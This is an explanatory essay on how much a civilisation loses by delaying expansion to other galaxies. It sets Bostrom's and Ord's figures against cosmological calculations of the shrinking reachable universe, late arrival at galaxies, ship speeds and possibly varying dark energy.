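# Why delaying expansion trims only the far edge of the reachable universe

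## What a delayed departure costs, and two ways of counting it

The longer a civilisation able to settle other galaxies waits to set out, the less it can ever do. While it waits, the expansion of space carries the most distant galaxies permanently out of reach, and stars everywhere burn through their fuel with nobody there to use the light. By delaying, the civilisation loses the value it would have created with those galaxies and that starlight. Cosmologists can measure the physical loss fairly well. How much the loss matters is an ethical question, and the usual answer seems at first to contradict those measurements.

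The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses at least ten trillion potential human lives, or about 10^29 if people live as computer simulations. Despite this loss, he concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should put safety well ahead of speed. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, answers "Not really" to the question of whether there is cause to rush, though he calculates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year.

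### How Bostrom reaches his figures

Both estimates start from the Virgo Supercluster, the loose collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom assumes it contains about 10^13 stars.

For the lower figure he supposes that 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star, somewhat more than live on Earth now. The supercluster could then hold 10^23 people at a time. His arithmetic implies that a life lasts about a century, so a century of delay loses 10^23 lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^13 lives a second, which he gives as "over ten trillion".

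The higher figure is for minds run on computers instead of in biological bodies. Bostrom cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and he puts the human brain at 10^17 or less. One star could therefore support 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38. Dividing 10^38 by the number of seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which he rounds to 10^29. He also mentions a larger estimate, 10^46 lives per century, that Milan Ćirković derived from the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom doesn't rely on it because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost entropy to productive use, and no known technology comes close.

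These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The number of people per star is only a supposition, and the higher figure assumes that simulated minds have experiences like ours. Bostrom also assumes that the lives would be worth living. He says the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge. He deliberately chose a small region, because the larger the region, the harder it is to be sure that no other civilisation will settle part of it first.

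His figures count only stars that shine unused until somebody arrives. They leave out the galaxies that a late starter never reaches, a loss that depends on how space expands.

### Why the reachable universe is finite and shrinking

The space between galaxies is stretching, so distant galaxies recede from us, and the farther ones recede faster. Gravity keeps smaller structures from being pulled apart, so our galaxy and its 54 companions in the Local Group will stay together, while every galaxy outside the group drifts away.

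Cosmologists track the expansion of space with the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at a given time relative to today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when the distances between galaxy groups have doubled. Dividing a distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which stays roughly constant for far-off galaxies because the expansion cancels out. A galaxy 10 billion light years away today will be 20 billion light years away when a(t) reaches 2, but its comoving distance will still be 10 billion light years.

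In the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up, and Ord gives the long-run pattern as a doubling of lengths every 12 billion years. This is what makes reach finite. Light crosses one light year of space every year, but as space grows, each light year of space makes up less of the comoving distance to the next galaxy. In a year at time t, light gains only 1/a(t) light years of comoving distance. Suppose the doubling pattern held exactly from today. Light leaving now would gain about 8.7 billion light years of comoving distance in the first 12 billion years, half that in the next 12 billion, half again in the next, and so on. The gains never stop, but their sum never passes 17.3 billion light years. In symbols, the farthest comoving distance that light leaving at time t can reach is

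r(t) = c ∫ dt′/a(t′), taken from t to the infinite future,

where c is the speed of light. With the measured expansion history the answer for a departure today is 16.5 billion light years. It comes out a little below 17.3 because space is currently growing at a faster proportional rate than it will in the long run.

The standard name for this boundary is the event horizon. It exists only if the expansion accelerates, as the astrophysicist Tamara Davis notes in *The Expanding Universe* (2026). Ord calls the region inside it the affectable universe. A plainer name is the reachable universe, since it contains all the galaxies that something leaving now could ever reach, at any speed. Ord puts their number at about 20 billion, less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe.

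A later departure leaves out the first part of the sum, the period when light makes the most progress. Waiting one year shrinks the reachable radius by about one light year, and the galaxies in that outer shell become permanently unreachable. In about 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group will be reachable.

Real ships would be slower than light. A ship travelling at a constant fraction of light speed reaches the same fraction of the comoving distance that light could, so at a tenth of light speed the reachable volume is a thousandth as large. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation could send large numbers of self-replicating probes to other galaxies using little time and energy on an astronomical scale. If they are wrong, delay matters much less than Bostrom and Ord suppose, because there would be little to lose.

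The standard model, in which dark energy (the unexplained cause of the acceleration) keeps a constant density, could also be wrong. Davis reports hints from two kinds of measurement that dark energy may vary over time. A modest departure from the model would change little, since reach stays finite as long as the expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped for good, the limit on reachable galaxies would disappear, and waiting would no longer put any of them permanently out of range. If dark energy grew denser instead, the expansion could tear apart every structure at a definite future date, though Davis considers this unlikely on theoretical grounds.

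### How long the stars will shine

The other clock, the aging of stars, is much slower. *A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin 1997) describes the future of stars and galaxies and names the present period the Stelliferous Era, or stellar era. A star like the Sun lasts about 10 billion years. Lighter stars burn their fuel so slowly that one with a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts about 10 trillion years, and light stars are by far the most common. About 80% of all the stars that have ever formed have not aged noticeably.

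New stars will keep forming too. At the current rate of star formation, a typical disk galaxy would use up its gas in only 5 to 15 billion years. But star formation slows as gas grows scarce, which stretches the supply to a few hundred billion years. Dying stars also return some of their gas, and a little more falls in from outside, so Adams and Laughlin put the end of star formation somewhere between one trillion and 100 trillion years. The last small stars burn out at around the same time. They calculate that our galaxy should still shine as brightly as about 10 billion Suns a trillion years from now, because small stars brighten as they age. On the longest of these estimates, about one part in 7,000 of the universe's stellar era has passed.

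### Total value as an area

To work out what share of the future's value a delay would lose, we need a measure of the total. Ord gives one in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. He plots v(t), the value a civilisation produces per year at time t, against time. The total value of the future, V, is the area under this curve from now until the end, which equals the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. A delay slides the rest of the curve to the right, and the loss is the old area minus the new one.

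What v(t) measures depends on one's theory of value. For a classical utilitarian it is the happiness minus the suffering in a year, but on other theories it could include knowledge, art or the state of the natural world. The method works only if value can be at least roughly added up and each portion of it belongs to a particular time, so that the total is the sum over times. Many views meet these conditions, including some on which extra people alive at the same time add less and less value. A view that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not, because the value of adding a happy life in one century would then depend on how people fared in all the others.

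Ord also doesn't discount value merely because it comes later, and his finding that delay loses little depends heavily on this choice. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 1% a year, delaying the whole curve by one year would cut its discounted total by about 1%, however many trillions of years it ran. Ord rejects discounting here because he thinks the usual grounds for it apply to money rather than to value itself, and because he thinks people deserve equal treatment whenever they live. Most moral philosophers agree with him. For a reader who disagrees, the loss from delay would be far larger than it appears in the rest of the argument.

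### Absolute and relative loss

The absolute loss from a delay is an amount, such as a number of galaxies or lives, and the relative loss is that amount as a share of the total. Bostrom's per-second figures are absolute losses. To find the relative loss, suppose the supercluster stays useful for a billion years, a deliberately low guess, and supports the same number of people throughout. A year's delay then loses one part in a billion of what the supercluster could yield. This share is the same for the biological and simulated estimates, although their absolute losses differ by a factor of 10^15, because the number of people per star appears in both the loss and the total and cancels out.

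The right measure of the loss depends on the alternative to delay. Bostrom and Ord consider the case where waiting might raise the chance that the civilisation gets to expand at all. If p is that chance, V is the value of the future if it does expand, and failure is worth roughly zero, then the expected value is p × V. Losing a millionth of V lowers the expected value by the same amount as losing a millionth of p, whether V is 10^30 lives or 10^50. We can therefore compare a delay with a change in the odds using only the two proportions, without knowing V, which is the most uncertain quantity. This is why Ord writes that "for most purposes it is the relative scale that matters", and why Bostrom can argue that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

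On the additive view of value, losing ten trillion lives is just as bad however many more lives there would be elsewhere. The relative measure is consistent with this, because it only puts two losses from the same total on a common scale. If a delay brings no benefit, the full absolute loss is a reason to leave sooner. The absolute figure is also the right one for comparing delay with a good that does not grow with the size of the future, such as relieving poverty this year. Bostrom accepts that, judged by its effect on total value, bringing settlement forward by a single second would beat almost any other philanthropic project. The claim that haste matters little therefore applies only when haste is compared with safety, or with anything else that improves the whole future by some proportion.

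### The argument in premises

Neither author sets the reasoning out as a list, but it comes to this:

1. The outer shell that a delay puts out of reach is thin compared with the reachable universe.
2. In each galaxy still within reach, the time lost is short compared with the time for which that galaxy remains useful.
3. Value adds up across places and times.
4. No rival takes what the civilisation leaves waiting.

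Therefore a delay costs only a small share of the total value of the future.

The first two premises can be checked by measurement, and whether they hold depends on the length of the delay. Nobody would claim they hold for a delay of 10 billion years. The third premise, that a small loss of space and time is a small loss of value, also assumes that value is spread fairly evenly. If a civilisation produced most of its value in the last century before a fixed end, and starting late meant losing that century, the loss would be severe even though the time lost was short. The fourth premise has the least evidence. Ord sets alien life aside when he calculates what a civilisation could reach, and Bostrom, by choosing a single supercluster, concedes that the premise is less certain for larger regions.

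The following sections test these premises on delays of one year, one century and one million years, starting with the galaxies at the edge.

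## Galaxies lost at the edge after a year, a million years and a billion years

The first premise of the argument is that the outer shell is thin. Each year of delay shortens the reachable universe's radius of 16.5 billion light years by about one light year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, this removes about three parts in 16.5 billion of the reachable volume. The estimate fails for very long delays and for very slow ships.

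### From the expansion rate to the yearly edge loss

Two ingredients control the expansion today. Matter thins out as space grows, so its density falls in proportion to 1/a³, while dark energy, in the standard model, keeps the same density. Ord takes matter to be 30.8% of the present total and dark energy 69.2%. He takes the present expansion rate, H₀, to be one part in 14.4 billion a year. The rate at any later time is then

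H(a) = H₀ √(0.308/a³ + 0.692).

As a grows, the matter term shrinks toward zero and the rate settles at about one part in 17.3 billion a year, which gives the long-run doubling time of 12 billion years.

Since a grows by a × H(a) a year, the integral for the reachable radius can run over the scale factor instead of over time:

r = c ∫ da / (a² H(a)), taken from a = 1 to infinity.

Ord evaluates it with a spreadsheet of about 6,000 rows and gets 16.5 billion light years. Waiting removes the first slice of the integral, so the radius changes at the rate

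dr/dt = −c/a(t).

The scale factor a equals 1 today, so the comoving radius of the reachable sphere is shrinking by one light year per year. This rate doesn't depend on what dark energy does in the future, though the size of the sphere does.

For a thin shell, the proportional loss of volume is three times the proportional loss of radius:

ΔV/V ≈ 3 Δr/r = 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Each year of delay puts about 1 in 5.5 billion of the reachable galaxies beyond reach. A century of delay loses 1 in 55 million, and a million years loses 1 in 5,500. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) rounds the yearly figure to 1 in 5 billion and argues that a loss this slow does not call for "a grand strategy of haste".

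Astronomers can already see the galaxies at this edge. Their light arrives stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength, a redshift of 1.8, and Davis notes that galaxies at this redshift are just now crossing the event horizon. The light left them about 10 billion years ago. They will stay in view, growing fainter and redder, long after it is too late for a ship to leave here and reach them.

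Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away are receding faster than light, but light sent from here can still reach some of them. Ord complains that many people, including cosmologists, wrongly conclude that nothing sent from here could ever reach them. The space between us and the light also expands, so the light's distance from us comes to grow by more than one light year a year, and it can overtake some of these galaxies. Placing the edge at 14.4 billion light years would leave out about a third of the reachable universe.

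The reachable region has been shrinking since the Big Bang. Light that set out from here at that time could have reached galaxies now 62.9 billion light years away, so about 98% of the original volume is already out of reach. The radius also used to shrink faster. When the universe was a billion years old, its scale factor was 0.15 and the radius shrank by nearly seven light years each year.

### Counting the galaxies in the shell

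To count the galaxies in the shell, Ord uses a 2016 estimate by Conselice and colleagues of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years. In units of a million light years, the sphere has a radius of 16,500 and a surface area, 4πr², of about 3.4 billion square units. The shell lost in a year is one light year thick, or a millionth of a unit, so its volume is about 3,400 cubic units. Multiplying by 0.0009 gives 3.1 galaxies, which matches Ord's figure of three a year. A century of delay loses about 300 galaxies, and a million years loses about three million.

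Ord applies the same density to the whole sphere and gets about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the count is so uncertain. Galaxies vary enormously in size, and surveys may have missed many small, faint ones. If the true density were ten times higher, a year's delay would lose 30 galaxies instead of three, but the reachable total would also be ten times higher, so the share lost would still be 1 in 5.5 billion. That share is much more certain than the number of galaxies lost because it depends only on the radius.

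Ord also estimates that thousands of stars are lost every second. This fits the lower end of his estimate that the reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, but the upper end would imply a loss of hundreds of thousands a second.

Three galaxies a year is an average, and the loss in any one year is unlikely to match it. Gravity holds groups and clusters together, so a ship that can reach any part of a group can go on to the rest, and the whole group slips out of reach at once. If every galaxy belonged to a group of 55, the size of the Local Group, an average of three galaxies a year would mean losing one group about every 18 years. A one-year delay would usually lose no galaxies, with a small chance of losing 55 or, if a large cluster lay at the edge, a thousand or more.

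The expected loss is still three galaxies, which is the right estimate for someone who doesn't know which groups are about to become unreachable. On the same assumption about group size, a million-year delay would lose more than 50,000 separate groups, so the jumps would average out and the total would differ little from the smooth calculation.

### How the loss builds up over longer delays

Ord gives the share of reachable galaxies lost to delays of one million to 150 billion years. His figures are rounded, and his equations give slightly different values.

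| Delay | Share lost, as Ord gives it | Share lost, less rounded | Radius left (billion light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.018% | 16.499 |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.18% | 16.49 |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1.8% | 16.4 |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 17% | 15.5 |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 83% | 9.1 |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | 99.9999997% | Local Group only |

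In the first three rows, a delay ten times as long loses ten times as many galaxies, because the shell is so thin that its inner surface is almost as large as its outer one. A million-year delay cuts the radius by one part in 16,500, so almost as many galaxies are lost in the last year of the wait as in the first. Ord estimates that a delay of about 50 million years would lose 1% of the galaxies, and the unrounded rate gives 55 million.

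A billion-year delay loses 16.6% of the reachable galaxies, less than the 18.2% given by multiplying the yearly edge loss by a billion. The reachable sphere shrinks during the delay, and a shell of the same thickness around a smaller sphere holds fewer galaxies, which lowers the figure to 17.1%. Space also grows by about 7%, so by the end each year takes only 0.93 light years off the comoving radius, which lowers the loss to 16.6%. By then about 2.5 galaxies are lost each year instead of three. After 10 billion years, the rate is one galaxy every two years.

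The number of galaxies lost each year falls almost exactly in proportion to the number remaining. The share lost in a year is 3c divided by a × r, the distance to the edge with the expansion of space included. That distance changes little, rising from 16.5 billion light years now towards 17.3 billion in the far future. A year of delay therefore loses about 1 part in 5.5 billion of the galaxies still reachable now, and about 1 part in 5.8 billion for a civilisation that starts tens of billions of years later. The number of reachable galaxies shrinks much as a radioactive sample decays, with a half-life of about 4 billion years.

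A civilisation that has already waited a billion years has lost a sixth of the galaxies it could have reached, but waiting another year would still lose it no larger a share of the remainder than a year's wait would lose us now. That share never becomes large, however long the civilisation has already waited. The danger is that repeated delays, each of which looks negligible, could add up to billions of years.

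Ord's last row differs from the smooth calculation because gravity has gathered the galaxies of the Local Group together. By 150 billion years, the comoving radius has shrunk to about 6.3 million light years. A sphere that size would hold about one galaxy at the average density, but this one holds all 55 in the Local Group. Ord gets his figure of 99.9999997% lost by comparing those 55 with the 20 billion galaxies reachable today. No more galaxies are lost with further delay.

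On these figures, the first premise holds easily for delays of a year, a century or a million years. It is still roughly true at 100 million years, but false at 10 billion. A delay also means arriving later at every galaxy inside the shell, which is a separate loss with its own timescale.

### Slower ships

Everything so far assumes travel at the speed of light. At a constant fraction f of that speed the reachable radius is f times as large, and each year of delay takes f light years off it. The proportional loss is then

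3f / (f × 16.5 billion),

and f cancels. The absolute loss does not stay the same, because the number of reachable galaxies depends on f³.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Reachable radius (light years) | Reachable galaxies | Average loss from delay | Yearly edge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 billion | 17.5 billion | 3 a year | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| 50% | 8.25 billion | 2.2 billion | 3 in 8 years | 1 in 5.5 billion |
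| 10% | 1.65 billion | 17.5 million | 3 in 1,000 years | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| 2% | 330 million | 140,000 | 3 in 125,000 years | 1 in 5.5 billion |

The argument therefore doesn't depend on how fast intergalactic ships could travel, which nobody knows. If the practical limit is 10% of light speed, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as it could at light speed, but a delay would put the same share of them out of reach. Slower ships would bring complete isolation sooner, however. Ord calculates that ships limited to 2% of light speed would be unable to leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years, rather than 150 billion.

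Expansion slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes, so to hold a constant speed the ship has to keep its engines running, or stop along the way and accelerate again. Ord thinks the stops would matter little, because the gaps between galaxies are so long that a ship would spend most of its time near top speed.

A ship could instead launch once and coast. Loeb (2022), in *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity*, calculates how far it would get. The speed of an object moving well below light speed falls as 1/a, so the comoving distance it gains each year falls as 1/a², and the total is finite even over unlimited time. Starting at 1% of light speed, a hundred times faster than any chemical rocket so far, a coasting ship would cover at most about 85 million light years. A ship that kept up the same speed would cover 165 million. Coasting therefore roughly halves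 the radius and cuts the number of reachable galaxies to about an eighth. It has little effect on the relative loss from delay, which is about 1 part in 6 billion a year for a coasting ship leaving now.

Ship speed matters much more than leaving early. Ord remarks that a year's delay would be worth it if it made ships faster by even 1 part in 5 billion. An even smaller gain, 1 part in 16.5 billion, is enough to replace the galaxies lost, because reachable volume depends on the cube of speed. After a million-year delay, a civilisation whose ships had improved from 50% to 50.003% of light speed would reach as many galaxies as if it had left at once. Doubling the speed from 10% to 20% would make up for a delay of nearly 12 billion years. These comparisons consider only the number of galaxies reached, and a civilisation whose ships already travel close to the speed of light has little speed left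 to gain.

The cancellation fails for ships slower than about 2% of light speed, because the calculation treats galaxies as evenly spread, which is a fair approximation only over large distances. Cosmologists often put the threshold at a radius of about 300 million light years. For randomly placed spheres larger than this, the standard deviation in mass is less than the average mass. This is still only weak evenness, since some empty regions are larger than that. A ship at 10% of light speed could reach more than a hundred superclusters, so the differences between them would largely average out. A ship at 2% could reach a region about the size of our own supercluster, where the arrangement of nearby galaxies would begin to affect the result.

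A ship that could keep up only 0.3% of light speed would have a reachable radius of about 50 million light years, which puts the Virgo cluster right at the edge. At the average density, a sphere of that size would contain fewer than 500 galaxies, but the Virgo cluster alone has about 1,000. The smooth estimate of 1 part in 5.5 billion a year would be useless to a civilisation with such ships, because a short delay at the wrong moment could put most of the galaxies it might ever have reached out of reach, while a delay of millions of years at another time might make no difference.

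Ships slower than about 0.2% of light speed can't escape the Milky Way from Earth's position. Ord mentions ways around this, such as moving outward in stages to places where the escape speed is lower, or using stars that drift between the galaxies as stopping points. If none of these worked, the civilisation would stay in one galaxy no matter when it started, so delay wouldn't put any more galaxies out of reach.

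### If dark energy is not constant

The radius of 16.5 billion light years is based on the assumption that dark energy's density stays constant. Cosmologists describe departures from this with w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. If w is higher, dark energy thins out as space expands, and if w is lower, dark energy grows denser.

If w were −0.8 for ever and Ord's other values stayed the same, the reachable radius would be about 23.7 billion light years. Each year of delay would still shorten it by one light year, so the share of reachable galaxies lost would drop to 1 in 7.9 billion, even though the larger sphere would lose about six galaxies a year. If w were −1.1, the radius would be about 14.3 billion light years and the share lost each year would be 1 in 4.8 billion. Expansion would then tear everything apart in a little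 over 110 billion years, and such an end date raises separate questions about delay.

The change is much larger if w rises above −1/3 and stays there, because the expansion then stops accelerating and the outer shell disappears. Loeb's *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy* gives the example of a universe dominated by matter, where a(t) grows only as t^(2/3) and the integral for the radius has no limit. Loeb expects the finite limit to hold unless dark energy weakens significantly within about 50 billion years.

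Recent surveys hint that dark energy may be weakening. *A New Window on Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) reports that galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, combined with measurements of the oldest light in the universe, differ by 3.1 sigma from what a constant dark energy density predicts. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 500 trials. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, added supernovae and the bending of light by matter to these kinds of data and found a 3.0 sigma difference. Leaving out any one kind of evidence gave between 2.3 and 3.2 sigma, so the hint doesn't rest on a single method. But physicists usually ask for 5 sigma before they announce a discovery. Tucker (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, combined 2,884 supernovae with other data and got 2.5 or 3.1 sigma, depending on the statistical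 method. A Bayesian comparison only weakly favoured changing dark energy over a constant density.

These analyses fit the past with a simple formula, w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a). Abbott and colleagues' best values are w₀ = −0.82 and wₐ = −0.63, so w is rising. If the formula held into the future, acceleration would end in roughly 9 billion years. Dark energy would then fade and matter would dominate again, as *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?* (2025) also describes. But the formula was chosen for convenience, and the data do not test it that far into the future.

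Stronger claims have less support. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) reports that a team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested in 2025 that the expansion is not accelerating now. Lea (2026) reports in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that astronomers have since found the acceleration intact. Schilling (2026) mentions in *Dark energy could be fading* a remote possibility that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe will collapse. The Euclid space telescope's first data for testing cosmological models are due in June 2027, according to Aussel (2026) in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*.

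## Galaxies still reached, but later

A civilisation that sets out later arrives later at the billions of galaxies still within its reach. The argument's second premise is that this lost time is short compared with how long each galaxy remains useful. For distant galaxies, the lost time is much longer than the initial delay, because the expansion of space during the journey increases it.

### How a delay grows during the journey

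Suppose two ships leave at light speed in the same direction, one a year after the other. They start one light year apart. Neither gains on the other, so the gap stays at one light year of comoving distance, but the actual gap widens with the scale factor. If the first ship reaches a galaxy when space has grown fivefold, the second is five light years behind and arrives five years later. The rule is

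lateness on arrival = delay at departure × a(T),

where a(T) is the scale factor on the date of arrival. It holds as long as the lateness is short compared with the 12 billion years in which lengths double.

Astronomers see the same effect in light travelling the other way. Ord notes that events in a galaxy at the edge of the reachable universe appear to happen about three times slower, because space has expanded almost threefold while their light travelled here.

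The stretching is slight for nearby galaxies. The Virgo cluster is 50 million light years away, and space grows by only a third of a percent during the trip, so a delay of one year means arriving a year and a day late. But most reachable galaxies are much farther away, with half of the reachable volume more than 13.1 billion light years from us. The table shows how late the arrival would be for galaxies at the median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile distances.

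| Share of reachable galaxies that are nearer | Distance now (light years) | Arrival | Scale factor on arrival | Lateness after a 1-year delay | After a century | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.1 billion | in 30 billion years | 5 | 5 years | 500 years | 5 million years |
| 90% | 15.9 billion | in 60 billion years | 30 | 30 years | 3,000 years | 30 million years |
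| 99% | 16.4 billion | in 100 billion years | 310 | 310 years | 31,000 years | 310 million years |

The arrival dates are Ord's rounded figures. His equations give 27, 58 and 98 billion years, and the table's scale factors are for those dates. Ships travelling at a constant fraction of light speed can reach a smaller region, but they fill it on the same schedule, so only the distances change.

These figures are small beside the 10 trillion years or so for which the smallest stars burn. *The End of the Main Sequence* (Laughlin, Bodenheimer and Adams, 1997) takes this as the period in which ordinary stars will dominate our galaxy's light. Five years is one part in two trillion of that period, and even the largest entry in the table, 310 million years, is one part in 32,000. Averaged over the nearest 99% of reachable galaxies, a one-year delay makes arrival about 13 years later, or one part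 in 750 billion. That is less than a hundredth of the yearly edge loss of 1 in 5.5 billion.

### Which years a late settlement loses

This comparison treats all years as equally valuable. Whether they are depends on how a settlement produces value.

A settlement may take a certain time to build itself up and then run until the stars die. Arriving five years late then delays its whole history by five years, so it loses its last five years when the stars die. Alternatively, value may come directly from starlight, so that each year is worth whatever the settlement can do with that year's light. The settlement then keeps its last years but loses the light the galaxy shed in the five years before anyone arrived. Only one of these losses can apply, and they would be equal if galaxies shone steadily and then went out.

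Galaxies may come fairly close to this. Adams, Laughlin and Graves (2004), in *Red Dwarfs and the End of the Main Sequence*, show a predicted light curve for the Milky Way from an unpublished calculation by two of them. The brightness stays roughly constant for about 800 billion years, falls gently for about 7 trillion more, and drops rapidly after about 8 trillion years. The galaxy stays bright for so long because its small stars brighten as they age. In Laughlin and colleagues' model, a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass starts at 0.04% of the Sun's brightness and reaches about 0.3% after 5.7 trillion years. Its material mixes throughout, so it can burn nearly all its hydrogen, while the Sun will burn only about 10%.

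However, the flat part of this curve can't be at today's brightness, because the stars don't have enough fuel. The Sun will shine for about 10 billion years on a tenth of its hydrogen, so a solar mass of stars that burned all its hydrogen could supply the Sun's brightness for about 100 billion years. A galaxy of 100 billion stars averaging half the Sun's mass would burn all its hydrogen in about 150 billion years if it shone as brightly as 34 billion Suns, which Adams and Laughlin give as typical of present galaxies. To stay level for 800 billion years, it would have to shine at no more than about 6 billion Suns, less than a fifth of that typical brightness. New stars would add some fuel, but the Milky Way's remaining gas is a modest fraction of the mass already in its stars.

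So galaxies must dim considerably before their output levels off, and they have already begun to dim. *Galaxy And Mass Assembly* (2017), a study of the combined light of galaxies over roughly the past 8 billion years, found that their energy output has been falling and that young stars still dominate it. The rate of further dimming therefore depends at first on how fast star formation declines, and estimates of that decline vary widely.

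- *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time* (2016) extends the measured trend into the future and finds that the rate of star formation drops below a hundred-thousandth of its present value in 56 billion years. It also uses a gentler decline with a timescale of about 50 billion years, based on how long the cold gas now in galaxies would last at the present rate.
- Oh, Peacock and Khochfar (2021), in *Evolving beyond z = 0*, ran simulations until the universe was about 96 billion years old. Star formation peaked and then declined. In a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, the division of matter between stars and gas stopped changing about 16 billion years from now. Star formation picked up again near the end of some runs, which they put down to the simulation's rules for when gas turns into stars.
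- Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, calculate that about 27% of ordinary matter will eventually have turned into stars. An inventory in Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, puts about 5% of it in stars today. If both figures are right, most star formation is still to come.

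For a single galaxy, then, the two kinds of loss differ greatly. If a galaxy has fuel for about 150 billion years at today's brightness, losing five years of that light loses one part in 30 billion of the total. Five years out of 10 trillion is one part in two trillion, about 70 times less. A settlement that loses its final years also loses the dimmest light. The value of those years would depend on what a mature civilisation could do with so little power.

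### One formula for both losses

Neither Ord nor Bostrom combines the outer shell and the late arrivals in a single formula, but one follows from the definitions. Suppose there are n galaxies per unit of comoving volume, and that each year the civilisation holds a galaxy, up to some end date, is worth the same. Let r(t) now be the comoving distance that light-speed ships leaving today have reached by date t, and let R be the reachable radius of 16.5 billion light years, which r(t) approaches but never passes.

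On date t the civilisation holds (4/3)πn r(t)³ galaxies. Adding this up from departure to the end date gives the total number of galaxy-years:

total = (4/3)πn ∫ r(t)³ dt.

If the ships leave a year later, the frontier is one comoving light year short on every later date, and the civilisation is missing a layer of 4πr(t)²nc galaxies. Adding up these missing layers over the same period gives

loss per year of delay = 4πnc ∫ r(t)² dt.

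After 100 billion years r(t) is within half a percent of R. If the end date is much later than that, the frontier spends nearly all the time close to R, so the total approaches (4/3)πnR³ multiplied by the length of the future, and the loss approaches 4πncR² multiplied by the same length. The share lost is then

3c/R,

which is the yearly edge loss. If the stars die in 10 trillion years, the exact share is only 0.06% higher than this, and if they die in one trillion years it is 0.6% higher. In absolute terms, with the later date, each year of delay loses about 31 trillion galaxy-years out of a total of roughly 1.7 × 10²³.

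Including the late arrivals hardly changes the answer because the formula already contains both losses, and the edge loss is the limit of their sum. Adding up how late the ships arrive at each galaxy gives the same integral. In a short time dt around date T, the frontier advances by c dt/a(T) and reaches 4πr²nc dt/a(T) new galaxies. A year's delay makes the ships a(T) years late at each of them. Multiplying the number of galaxies by the lateness cancels the scale factor and leaves 4πr²nc dt.

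A galaxy in the outer shell is thus an extreme case of a late arrival, because the ships never reach it. This formula already includes the loss of the shell, so adding another 1 in 5.5 billion for it would count it twice.

How much of the loss comes from the shell and how much from late arrivals depends on how long the stars last. Ships leaving today would take at least 400 billion years to get to the galaxies in the shell, which a one-year delay puts out of reach. If the stars last 10 trillion years, about 96% of the loss comes from the shell and 4% from late arrivals elsewhere. If the stars last only one trillion years, the galaxies in the shell would have been in use for much less time, and the split is about 60% to 40%. The total share lost is nearly the same in both cases.

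The formula also shows how much it matters that galaxies dim. On any date t, a civilisation that left a year late holds fewer galaxies than it otherwise would, by a fraction 3c/r(t). This fraction is 1 in 2.5 billion ten billion years from now, 1 in 4.4 billion when ships reach the median galaxy, and 1 in 5.5 billion in the long run. If value comes straight from starlight, the overall fractional loss is the average of these fractions, weighted by how much light the civilisation would be collecting at each time.

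As a deliberately harsh case, suppose all starlight fades exponentially with a timescale of 50 billion years and long-lived small stars add nothing. The share lost per year of delay is then 1 in 4.9 billion, only about a tenth more than if galaxies shone steadily for trillions of years. Galaxies at the edge matter less, because they would be dark or nearly dark by the time ships reached them, but arriving late at nearer galaxies matters more, and these changes largely offset each other.

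For delays of a century or a million years too, the share of galaxy-years lost matches the share of galaxies lost at the edge.

### If the civilisation can store energy

So far, a year's delay has mattered because stars shine for a limited time. But a civilisation that could take apart stars and use their mass directly wouldn't depend on their light. It would be limited by the amount of matter in each galaxy, and most of that matter would still be there if it arrived late.

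According to Ord, stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter spiralling into a black hole radiates 5.7%. He concludes that if a civilisation could use any reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, the starlight lost before it arrived "would be insignificant". Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star radiates about 0.07% of its mass over its life, and they take this as a reason a patient civilisation wouldn't bother to put out the stars.

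These percentages are too low for the smallest stars. According to Adams and colleagues, a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass burns about as much hydrogen as the Sun does. It must therefore release about as much energy, which is more than half a percent of its smaller mass. That is still about an eighth of what a black hole could extract, so Ord's conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin than his figure implies.

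A one-year delay means arriving at the median galaxy five years late. At today's typical brightness, the galaxy's stars radiate about 2 parts in 10 trillion of their mass in those five years. If the civilisation could have used 5.7% of the stars' mass, the lost light is about one part in 250 billion of the energy available.

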